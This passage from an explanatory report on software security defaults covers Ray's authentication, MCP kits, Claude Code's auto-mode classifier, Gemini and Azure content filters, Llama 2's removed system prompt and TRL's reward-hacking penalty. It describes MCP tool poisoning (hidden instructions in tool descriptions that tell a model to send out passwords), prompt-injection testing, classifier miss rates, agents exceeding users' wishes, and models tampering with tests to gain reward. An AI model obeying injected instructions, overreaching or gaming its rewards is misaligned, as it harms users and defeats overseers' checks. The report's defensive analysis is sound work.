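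2. The attacker changes the entry for `attacker.example` in DNS, the internet's directory of names, so that it points to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends another request to `attacker.example:8265`. The browser allows this because the name and port haven't changed, but the request now goes to Ray on the developer's computer.
4. Ray runs the command in the request.

Ray tried to block requests from web pages by rejecting any whose User-Agent, the line in which a program identifies itself, began with "Mozilla" (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). Browsers usually send such a line, but Firefox and Safari let a script replace it. Chrome doesn't, so the attack didn't work there.

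This attack is a problem for the trusted-network argument because it can succeed even when the firewall works. Someone outside the network gets a trusted machine inside it to send the request. A token would have stopped the attack, as Saglam points out, because a script from another site can't read or guess the token. So requiring a token can protect even an operator who has followed all of Anyscale's network advice.

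Version 2.52.0 also fixed the flaw directly, with better checks on requests from browsers, so anyone who installed it was safe from this attack with or without a token. CISA listed the flaw almost nine months later, when only people who hadn't upgraded were still at risk. Saglam advised teams to look for forgotten copies of Ray in lists of pinned packages, stored machine images and old notebook environments. CISA's listing is evidence that attackers were using the flaw, but it doesn't show how many computers they reached.

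### Why local clusters came first

Ray's developers are turning on token authentication by default in two stages. Version 2.59 covers local clusters, which run on one machine; pepy.tech's *ray* dates that version to 2 October 2026. Version 2.61 will cover all other clusters, and in mid-November the developers were still advising users to prepare for it.

Ray's network access depends on how the user starts it. A script can call `ray.init()` to start a small cluster on the same machine. The command `ray start --head` starts a head node that other machines can join, and `ray up` launches a whole cluster of rented machines.

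| How the user starts Ray | 2.52 to 2.58 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ray.init()` on one machine | No login | Creates a token and requires it | Creates a token and requires it |
| `ray start --head`, with a token already saved | No login | Requires the token | Requires the token |
| `ray start --head`, with no token | No login | Starts without a login and shows a warning | Refuses to start |
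| `ray up` | No login | No login unless the user sets one up | Creates a token and copies it to every machine |

The table assumes that the user hasn't set `RAY_AUTH_MODE`.

On a single machine, Ray can create a token itself, save it in the user's home folder, and read it from there whenever the same user runs Ray again. Many users will notice only a line in the log.

Every machine that belongs to a cluster or sends work to it needs the same token. If each machine created its own, the tokens wouldn't match and the machines would reject one another, so somebody has to copy one token to all of them. A cluster with a head node, 20 worker nodes and five people who submit jobs from their own laptops needs the token in 26 places. Ray can do some of this copying when it launches the machines itself, which is why `ray up` will need no extra steps in 2.61. It can't do so for machines an operator starts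 separately.

The obvious explanation for starting with local clusters is that the change was easier to make there, though Ray's developers haven't said so. The history of attacks explains the order less well. The clusters that Oligo found in 2024 were open to the internet, and a cluster set up the same way with version 2.59 can still start without a login. Protecting local machines still mattered, because they were the main target of the DNS rebinding attack.

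The first stage can also make the same commands work on one machine and fail on another. Suppose a developer runs a script that calls `ray.init()`, so Ray 2.59 saves a token. When the developer later runs `ray start --head`, Ray finds the token and requires it. A worker node on the same machine then can't join, because workers in this version ignore a saved token unless the user sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. If nobody had run the script on that machine, the worker would have joined, and the cluster would have had no login. A user who doesn't know about the saved token could be very confused and might set the override, `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`.

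Version 2.61 removes this inconsistency by making workers read the token too. According to Ray's documentation for that release, a worker without a token fails immediately, and the error message includes instructions to copy the token from the head node. This is much more useful than the bare "Connection refused" that MongoDB users saw after a similar change.

Turning the login off will take as much coordination as turning it on, because a protected cluster rejects machines that have the override and an unprotected cluster rejects machines that send a token. An operator who wants the old behaviour must set the override on every machine. The head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. A narrower override covers monitoring programs that collect statistics from the cluster. Without it, an operator whose monitoring broke might have disabled the login for everything.

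The new defaults will take time to reach people. Versions 2.53 to 2.58, which have the token but leave it off by default, made up at least 53% of Ray downloads over the three months to late October 2026, according to pepy.tech. This figure is a rough guide to what people use, because version 2.59 had been out for only about three weeks of that period and the counts include automated downloads.

### The same attack on the Model Context Protocol

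The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools, which might read files or search a database. A program called an MCP server provides the tools, and an AI application calls them for the model. Programmers often build servers with one of the project's official software development kits, each of which has its own defaults.

Some MCP servers exchange messages directly with an application on the same computer. Others use HTTP, like a website, so a malicious page can try to reach them by DNS rebinding. The TypeScript kit included a protection against this, but NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* records that it was off by default until version 1.24.0, in December 2025. With the protection off and no login on the server, a malicious site could use the server's tools or read its data. The MCP project already advised against running an HTTP server without a login.

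The kit's developers said they had left the protection off for backward compatibility, and they told people who ran a server locally to turn it on.

A stricter default could have blocked legitimate requests. The protection compares the name in each request with a list of names that the server accepts. The server rejects a request that names `attacker.example`, which isn't on the list, even though the request arrives at the right address. But a company's server might have a name that the kit's developers couldn't predict, and the server would also reject requests that use that name unless it was added to the list.

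The new default avoids most of this problem by covering only cases where the kit can work out the right names. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) explains that the default applies to servers created with the kit's `createMcpExpressApp()` function and run on the programmer's own machine. Programmers with a custom setup must still add the check themselves. Ray's developers also began with the case where the software could choose a safe setting without user input. In both projects, installing the new version doesn't protect every user.

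The change also did not carry over to the project's other kits. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), published four months later, describes the same insecure default in the Go kit, which kept it until version 1.4.0.

The TypeScript entry appeared on 2 December 2025, the same day VulnCheck rejected its own entry about Ray's token. Both entries had the same classification, which covers software that starts in an insecure state. The MCP developers accepted the report and changed their default, while Ray's developers had documented their assumption that Ray would run on trusted networks. Whether each entry stood seems to have depended at least as much on what the developers had promised as on what an attacker could do.

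### Which layer should protect the user

An AI agent typically combines a protocol kit, a framework that manages the agent, and a model, each from a different organisation. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) studied 12 of these setups and found that the organisations disagree about who should guard against a malicious MCP server.

Shaikh and Montaruli studied an attack that doesn't need DNS rebinding. Every MCP server describes its tools in ordinary language, and the framework passes these descriptions to the model. A malicious server can hide an instruction in a description, for example to send the user's passwords to an outside address. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports.

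| Who replied | Where they placed the responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of the MCP kit | With the application, which should review what the tools are about to do |
| LangChain, a framework for building agents | Somewhere other than its library, which passes on descriptions exactly as it receives them |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | With whoever connects the server, since AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted |
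| deepset, for its Haystack framework | With users, who should vet a server as they would any outside service |

Shaikh and Montaruli interpret LangChain's reply as leaving the problem to the companies that make models, but in the passage they quote, LangChain says only that the library is the wrong place for checks. They conclude that no one at any layer takes responsibility for the security of agents. Five reports about several different weaknesses are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

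Each reply is reasonable by itself. A kit can't know which actions a particular user would approve, and a library that altered descriptions could break legitimate tools. But a programmer who combines these products may assume that one of them does the checking.

Microsoft's and deepset's replies also resemble Anyscale's 2023 argument. Anyscale assumed that only trusted machines could reach a cluster, and Microsoft and deepset assume that users connect only to trustworthy servers. It is fair to expect a company with a security team to vet servers, but that is a lot to ask of someone who installs one from a public list to try out a new tool and may never see the descriptions given to the model. deepset agreed to make the risk clearer in its documentation.

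## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent with permission prompts relies on its user to vet each action. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file edit and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which a second AI model judges the agent's actions and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic justifies dropping the old default, which looks safer, by arguing that most users had stopped reading the prompts.

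### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user tells the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work within a project. The agent finds some on the team's shared server and writes a command to delete them. Under the old default it would have shown the user the command and waited. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens instead:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo.
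2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second model, called the classifier. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the case and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

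The classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval.

The second look in step 3 makes auto mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, adding it to the quick check reduced the share of employees' harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The unwanted actions were only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, so the true rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

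### Were users reading the prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Anthropic suggests that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

These two figures can't establish that. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

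A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in a custom test environment. The testers knew the session was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

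The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Anthropic also counted the disagreements, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking the testers as well would have stopped only six more commands. That number probably understates the benefit of asking a person, since people may read prompts more closely when they see two a day instead of fifty.

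Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. It also fits the PyCrypto experiment, in which most programmers heeded a fresh warning. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it didn't, some of the drop could reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

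Anthropic designed the study and had a commercial reason to want this result. It reports that among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might check more carefully when their company's database is at stake. But developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier, and it's hard to believe that working on their own projects would make most of them that much better.

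The experiment's choice of command is a more serious problem, because anybody should refuse a clearly dangerous command, whoever asks for it. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The user gave the instruction and is the best judge of that, so the experiment left out the cases where a person has the biggest advantage over the classifier.

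### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

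People chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions and not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode:

```
manual:     100 × 6.3% = 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000
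auto mode:  300 × 2.4% = 7.2 harmful sessions per 10,000
```

Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall despite the lower percentage. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often it flagged each kind of session.

Anthropic's customer stories are weaker evidence. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that rate. In March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that error rate, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include a block.

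Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested. The models themselves seem mostly responsible for this result. Even with all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

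In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that a classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the planted commands got past it. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Researchers have reported failures in such classifiers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its own is a guarantee. Willison would rather run agents without access to harmful tools or private data, so that less depends on human or automated judgement.

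### What developers report about approving actions

An independent survey suggests that developers often approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

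Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't necessarily review actions carefully. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent's actions can do damage that never shows up in the code it writes, for example if it copies a password to an outside server.

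Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent changed, were less likely to let through four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason may be that developers who approve freely run into more problems, since knowing about problems probably doesn't make people careless. Either way, the gap is some evidence against trying to fix approval fatigue by telling users to be careful.

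The survey's sample wasn't representative, and respondents reported their own habits. Wu and colleagues ran it in August and September 2026, while Anthropic was changing its default. Since 79% of respondents used Claude Code, some may have been describing prompts they no longer saw. Approving a routine web request at a glance can also be sensible. The survey supports Anthropic's premise that prompts get little scrutiny, but it didn't test whether a classifier does better.

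For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a lasting preference. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option carries this risk because it can turn one click made out of fatigue into a standing rule.

Asking people to write rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies beforehand. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods.

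### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox restricts what an agent can access without relying on a user or a classifier to judge each action. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes sandboxing and approval as separate settings in Codex. By default, the agent works freely inside its sandbox and asks the user before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

Claude Code has a sandbox too, but users have to turn it on.

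| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On by default | Optional |
| What runs without review | Commands and edits inside the sandbox | File reads and edits inside the project |
| Who reviews the rest by default | The user | The classifier |
| Main alternative | An automatic reviewer | Manual approval |

The sandbox greatly reduces the number of approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven, and in three of the denied cases the agent had to stop and ask a person.

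But many of the remaining prompts concerned ordinary network requests, and OpenAI found that frustrated users switched to "full access", which removes both the prompts and the sandbox. A sizeable minority of its own staff had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. OpenAI built the automatic reviewer, called Auto-review, largely to prevent these workarounds. Users still had to turn it on themselves in August 2026, when *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) described a new command-line option for doing so.

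A sandbox also doesn't distinguish good work from bad, so an agent confined to one folder can still ruin everything in it. Auto-review doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic objects that each new ability needs its own configuration and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. Sandboxing therefore has the compatibility problem common to stricter defaults, but here it breaks the task the user has just started.

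### Whom Anthropic moved, and when

Most of the default changes described so far enabled a protection that users had lacked. Anthropic instead removed a step that seemed protective, because its measurements suggested that the step provided little protection.

Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, and about 62% of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions with prompts and none in the rest, the old default of asking for approval stopped only about 10% overall.

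Auto mode spread in stages during 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Optional on the Team plan, as a research preview |
| May | Optional on the Pro plan |
| June | Optional for customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
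| Late October | Start of the rollout as the default in most other Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team |

Enterprise and cloud customers kept manual approval for longer so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic hoped to move them to auto mode within about a month, but it took about seven weeks. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) dates the release that moved them, version 2.1.283, to late September. As of December, auto mode is still the built-in starting mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*. People who run an older version outside the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans still start with manual approval.

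Anthropic has also kept adjusting what auto mode does by default. Since November, the default has been stricter for some users who turn off telemetry (the usage data that Claude Code sends back). If Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks them or refuses, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. A setting listed in the changelog (Anthropic, 2026) restores the old behaviour.

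Anthropic can also reverse a default quickly. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a 1 July release that let the agent continue if the user hadn't answered a question within 60 seconds. By mid-July, the company had made the timeout opt-in. PyTorch's maintainers couldn't have moved that fast because they had years of saved files to consider.

Compatibility still left its mark on Claude Code. Manual approval was originally called "default" mode, and many settings files presumably contain that word. Anthropic renamed it "Manual" in July but kept accepting the old name, so this setting now selects a mode that is no longer the default:

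```
{ "permissions": { "defaultMode": "default" } }
```

Anthropic handled users' own rules in a similar way. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any Python program run, because the commands they allow would never reach the classifier. It does not change the settings file, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

The new default also left pinned settings in place. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had set a default, while people who had chosen their own might see a single message offering to switch them to auto mode. This respects their choice, but it treats someone who pinned manual approval out of caution the same as someone who pinned bypass mode out of impatience. The second person has the most to gain from auto mode, but the new default reaches them only if they accept the offer.

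People who read every prompt under the old default had no reason to pin a setting, because they already had the one they wanted. Their settings therefore looked the same as those of people who clicked through without looking, and the rollout moved both groups to auto mode. Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for these careful readers. They got a notice about the change and can restore the prompts by pressing Shift+Tab until Claude Code returns to manual mode.

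## Content filters and training settings in model APIs and libraries

Anthropic dropped Claude Code's approval prompts because it trusted a classifier more than it trusted tired users. Google similarly turned off filters in the Gemini API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models. Google now says the models are safe enough without them.

### How Gemini's filters went from on to off

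The filters are classifiers that rate prompts and responses for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. A developer can set a threshold for each category. The "Block some" threshold, for example, stops anything with a medium or high probability of being harmful.

In mid-2024 Google listed "Block some" as the default in all four content filter categories. On 24 September 2024, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick announced new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash with the filters off by default (*Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, 2024). Google's *Safety settings* now lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

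| When | Default for the adjustable filters | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Block medium or high probability | This baseline suits most uses |
| September 2024, Gemini 1.5 version 002 | Not applied | Developers can choose what suits them |
| Now, Gemini 2.5 and later | Off | The model's "inherent safety" |

The reason from September 2024 is weak because developers using the API could already choose "Block none" under the old default. The change affected only those who hadn't chosen a setting. The current reason is better, because a model that refuses harmful requests leaves less for a filter to catch. But Google gives no figures for how much harmful material gets through with the filters off, and its *Understand and configure safety settings* warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them.

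Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick also reported that the new models refused fewer requests, so Google relaxed the filters and reduced refusals in the same release. Fewer refusals don't necessarily make a model less safe, since it can refuse less often by getting better at recognising harmless requests.

In 2024, Google's content filters were on by default, and Google told developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it. The filters are now off by default, but the advice is almost the same, so a developer who treats the default as a recommendation would leave them off.

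The documentation has also lagged behind the change. In late 2025, it stated in one paragraph that the API blocked medium-probability content by default, and further down that newer stable models blocked nothing by default. Google has since rewritten it. *Safety and content filters*, Google's equivalent page for cloud customers, gives Off as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but its instructions for one kind of request still label the medium threshold "default". A developer who reads the wrong line could believe that a filter is running when it isn't.

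Developers can set Gemini's adjustable filters to "Off", but some protections stay on regardless. Google lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that all Gemini models guard against, and it blocks responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers.

"Off" returns no ratings, while "Block none" still returns ratings that an application can use to make its own decisions. In the forum thread *Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories*, developers reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash kept blocking some content under "Block none" and that they had to send "Off" instead, which caused errors with other models. If they were right, the "Block none" override that had worked with an earlier model no longer fully worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

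### Azure's filters stay on

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, filters prompts and responses by default. It blocks hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm content of medium severity or higher. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's rules) and responses for protected text and code.

| | Gemini API, 2.5 and later | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
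| Adjustable harm filters | Off | On, from medium severity |
| Jailbreak filter | Off | On |
| Who can turn the harm filters off | Any developer | Only customers with Microsoft's approval |

Azure's "medium" threshold refers to how severe the content is, whereas the Gemini API's refers to how likely the content is to be harmful. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of harm than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more violent. Google's cloud version of the API uses both measures by default.

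Any Azure customer can make the harm filters stricter or looser, but turning them off requires approval. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* says only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and nobody can currently become one. So the loosest setting available to a new customer still blocks high-severity content.

Azure also leaves some protections off by default, including the one against prompt injection through documents. That check works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt are documents, so Microsoft can't simply switch it on for everyone. Ray's developers had a similar problem with sharing tokens across a cluster.

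An agent built on Microsoft's service normally inherits the content filters of its underlying model. According to Microsoft, a custom set of filters assigned to the agent completely replaces the model's set, so a developer who assigns a looser set weakens the agent's protection.

### What a stricter filter costs

Stricter filters also block legitimate work. dw-eastwind was building a system to price industrial safety equipment when Azure rejected a routine product search (*Azure OpenAI API*, 2026). After Google turned its filters off by default in 2024, Willison called it "a welcome change".

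A filter's benefit depends on how often the model itself refuses harmful requests. In a hypothetical example, an application receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The filter stops 80% of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give, but also blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests.

| | Model refuses 50 of the 100 | Model refuses 95 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the filter | 50 | 5 |
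| Harmful answers the filter stops | 40 | 4 |
| Legitimate requests the filter blocks | About 50 | About 50 |

For every harmful answer it stops, the filter blocks about one legitimate request with the weaker model and about twelve with the stronger model. That second ratio might be too high for insults but acceptable for instructions on making a weapon, which is an argument for keeping some filters permanently on and letting developers decide whether to use the others.

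The example assumes that the filter catches requests the model misses as reliably as it catches others. It could be less reliable, because a person who disguises a request well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too. Many more false blocks might be reasonable in an application for children than in one for novelists.

Turning a filter off doesn't stop a model from refusing. When an Azure customer still got refusals with the filters disabled, Jha (2025) explained that the refusals probably came from the model itself. A developer who wants fewer refusals may have to change the model or its instructions.

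### Dated versions and what happens when they retire

Providers of hosted models can introduce a new default without changing existing applications by tying it to a version of the model. Google did this in September 2024. A program that asked for version 001 of Gemini 1.5 kept the old filter default, and one that asked for version 002 got the new one. However, Google also offers names that move from one version to the next:

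```
gemini-1.5-flash-001      # keeps the old model and its filter default
gemini-1.5-flash-latest   # moves to version 002, with filters off by default
```

Willison (2024) wrote in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* that the "latest" names were due to switch within days. A developer who used one would have lost the default filters without editing anything. Some developers suspected that the name gemini-1.5-flash, which doesn't end in "latest" or a number such as "001", had also switched. One of them pointed out in *When did the model used by gemini-1.5-flash switch from gemini-1.5-flash-001 to gemini-1.5-flash-002?* that the release notes mentioned only the "latest" name.

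Microsoft's default content filters depend on when a customer deployed the model. In July 2024 it introduced DefaultV2, a stricter policy that added the jailbreak and protected-text filters. *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* states that new deployments would get this policy automatically and existing ones would keep their old filters.

Azure requests also include an API version, which is a date such as 2024-06-01. The API version determines which options a program can send and the format of the responses, so Microsoft can redesign the service without breaking old programs. It is separate from the model version and the filter policy.

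Keeping the same API version may not keep a content filter's behaviour the same. jaehyung1.lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported that Azure had stopped blocking certain questions although the API version and filter settings hadn't changed. The filter had previously rated the questions high for violence and now rated them low. They included requests for the latest IT news and for news about Yemen, so the new ratings were an improvement, but the customer hadn't expected them. Microsoft's support staff sent filter settings that resolved the case, but didn't explain the change in their published summary.

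Google's policy is not to update the adjustable filters for a model after releasing it, but the filters can change between models. ChrisMICDUP sent the same message, which contained swearing and a threat to kill, to versions 001 and 002 of a Gemini 1.5 model. Version 001 stopped with high ratings for harassment and dangerous content, while version 002 rated everything low or negligible. A developer who sets a threshold explicitly can still get different results after an upgrade.

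An application can keep its old default only while the provider runs the old model. Microsoft, for example, set 6 June 2025 as the retirement date for an early version of GPT-4. Go's version-tied defaults also expire, but a programmer can keep using an old copy of Go. Nobody outside the provider can run a retired hosted model, so the developer has to switch to a newer one, which comes with its own defaults.

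| Application written for Gemini in mid-2024 | After moving to a current model |
|---|---|
| Leaves the filter settings out | The adjustable filters are off |
| Sets "Block some" explicitly | The filters still block at that threshold, but may rate the same content differently |

Google has already deprecated Gemini 2.5, the oldest generation with the Off default, so applications that depended on the old default have few models left that use it. The change in the first row produces no error, so a developer may not notice that the application blocks less until a user complains. Setting the threshold in the code, even to the current default, would prevent this.

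### Llama 2's default instructions

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. When Meta released the code for its Llama 2 chat models in July 2023, it included a default system prompt with instructions to be helpful "while being safe", to avoid harmful or illegal content and to be socially unbiased. Users of an application with this prompt normally wouldn't see it.

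Meta removed the default prompt in August 2023. In *Llama 2*, the notes that accompany the code, the company explains that users had complained about false refusals, in which the model declines a question it should answer. The prompt's overly broad instructions to be cautious were one possible cause. Meta kept the prompt as an example, so the protection changed from opt-out to opt-in.

The notes don't show how many false refusals the prompt caused or how many harmful answers it prevented. The models had already had safety training, so the prompt may have added little protection. Or it may have added some, and Meta decided the protection wasn't worth the false refusals. Without both numbers, readers can't tell from the notes which default was safer overall.

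Removing the prompt from Meta's code left copies in other projects. In *Further update with slight improvements to the prompt template*, clayp proposed deleting the prompt from the instructions on another model's page. Hugging Face's Transformers library had its own setting, `use_default_system_prompt`, which its documentation lists as False by default.

However, the configuration file downloaded with a model can contain its own value for that setting. One such file still had the setting at True when Xenova added a chat template to it in *Add default chat template to tokenizer_config.json*. A chat template arranges the instructions and messages into the text the model receives. A template that followed this setting would insert Meta's prompt whenever the application didn't supply one, whatever the library's default was.

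Transformers used to provide a default chat template for models that lacked one, and the template could be wrong for the model without causing an error. Since version 4.44, the library has required an explicit template. In *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, John6666 (2025) directed a user who got the resulting error to instructions for supplying one. PyYAML's developers similarly began requiring callers to name a loader. Requiring an explicit choice breaks some programs, but it shows developers a setting that the default had hidden.

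### The image checker in Diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, includes a safety checker with its tools for the original Stable Diffusion models. The checker compares each generated image with a stored list of mostly sexual concepts and replaces the image with a black one if the match is close enough.

The Diffusers safety checker is on by default for models that include it, but anyone can turn it off by passing `safety_checker=None` when loading a model. The library shows a warning but still loads the model. Microsoft can require approval before a customer turns off a filter because the filter runs on Microsoft's computers. Diffusers runs on the user's machine, where its developers can't enforce anything, so its default mainly protects people who would rather not see the images it blocks or haven't thought about it, and does little to stop someone determined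 to make them.

False positives are a nuisance here too. A user whose harmless request returns only a black image has an obvious reason to remove the checker permanently.

### A training penalty that now starts at zero

Some defaults affect what a model learns. TRL, another Hugging Face library, trains language models using rewards. Its GRPO trainer has a model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to score well without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to tamper with the tests.

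The trainer has an optional penalty for drifting away from the original model. A coefficient called beta sets its strength. In simplified form, training tries to increase:

```
objective = reward − beta × divergence
```

The divergence measures how differently the trained model and the original choose their words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can either solve a task honestly but imperfectly or cheat for full marks, and that cheating takes it further from its original behaviour:

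| | Reward | Divergence | Objective, beta = 0 | Objective, beta = 0.04 | Objective, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Cheating | 1.0 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Cheating scores higher when beta, the weight of the penalty, is 0 or 0.04, and the honest answer scores higher when beta is 0.1. The two tie when beta is 0.05, which is the difference in reward (0.3) divided by the difference in divergence (6). A weak penalty can therefore reduce the advantage of cheating without eliminating it.

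The penalty measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original, whether or not the model is cheating. An honest method that earned full marks and was equally unlike the original behaviour would get the same scores as the cheat. At a beta of 0.1, training would favour the imperfect answer over this better one.

In 2025, TRL's developers lowered the default for beta from its original 0.04 to zero. They cited research in which models learned to reason well without the penalty. A beta of zero also saves memory, because the trainer no longer needs a copy of the original model for comparison.

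A default beta of zero, which turns the penalty off, isn't automatically unsafe. In many GRPO runs a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem, and a model can't easily get a wrong answer past such a check by writing strangely. The case for a penalty is stronger when another model provides the scores, because that model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Even when beta is zero, GRPO limits how far a single training step can shift the model towards any answer, although many small steps can still add up to a large change.

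Researchers can't tell from high training scores whether removing the penalty encourages reward hacking, since a model that cheats also gets high scores. They could test this by training copies of the same model at several values of beta on a task with a known loophole, then counting how often each copy used the loophole. They would need to compare runs with the same level of honest performance. The penalty slows all learning, so a model trained with it might cheat less only because it had learned less.

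## How security rules treat an insecure default

In most of the cases so far, developers themselves decided whether a default was safe enough, but outsiders can also put pressure on them. Security organisations catalogue insecure defaults as flaws, and the EU is making a safe default a legal condition of selling software.

### A catalogue entry for insecure defaults

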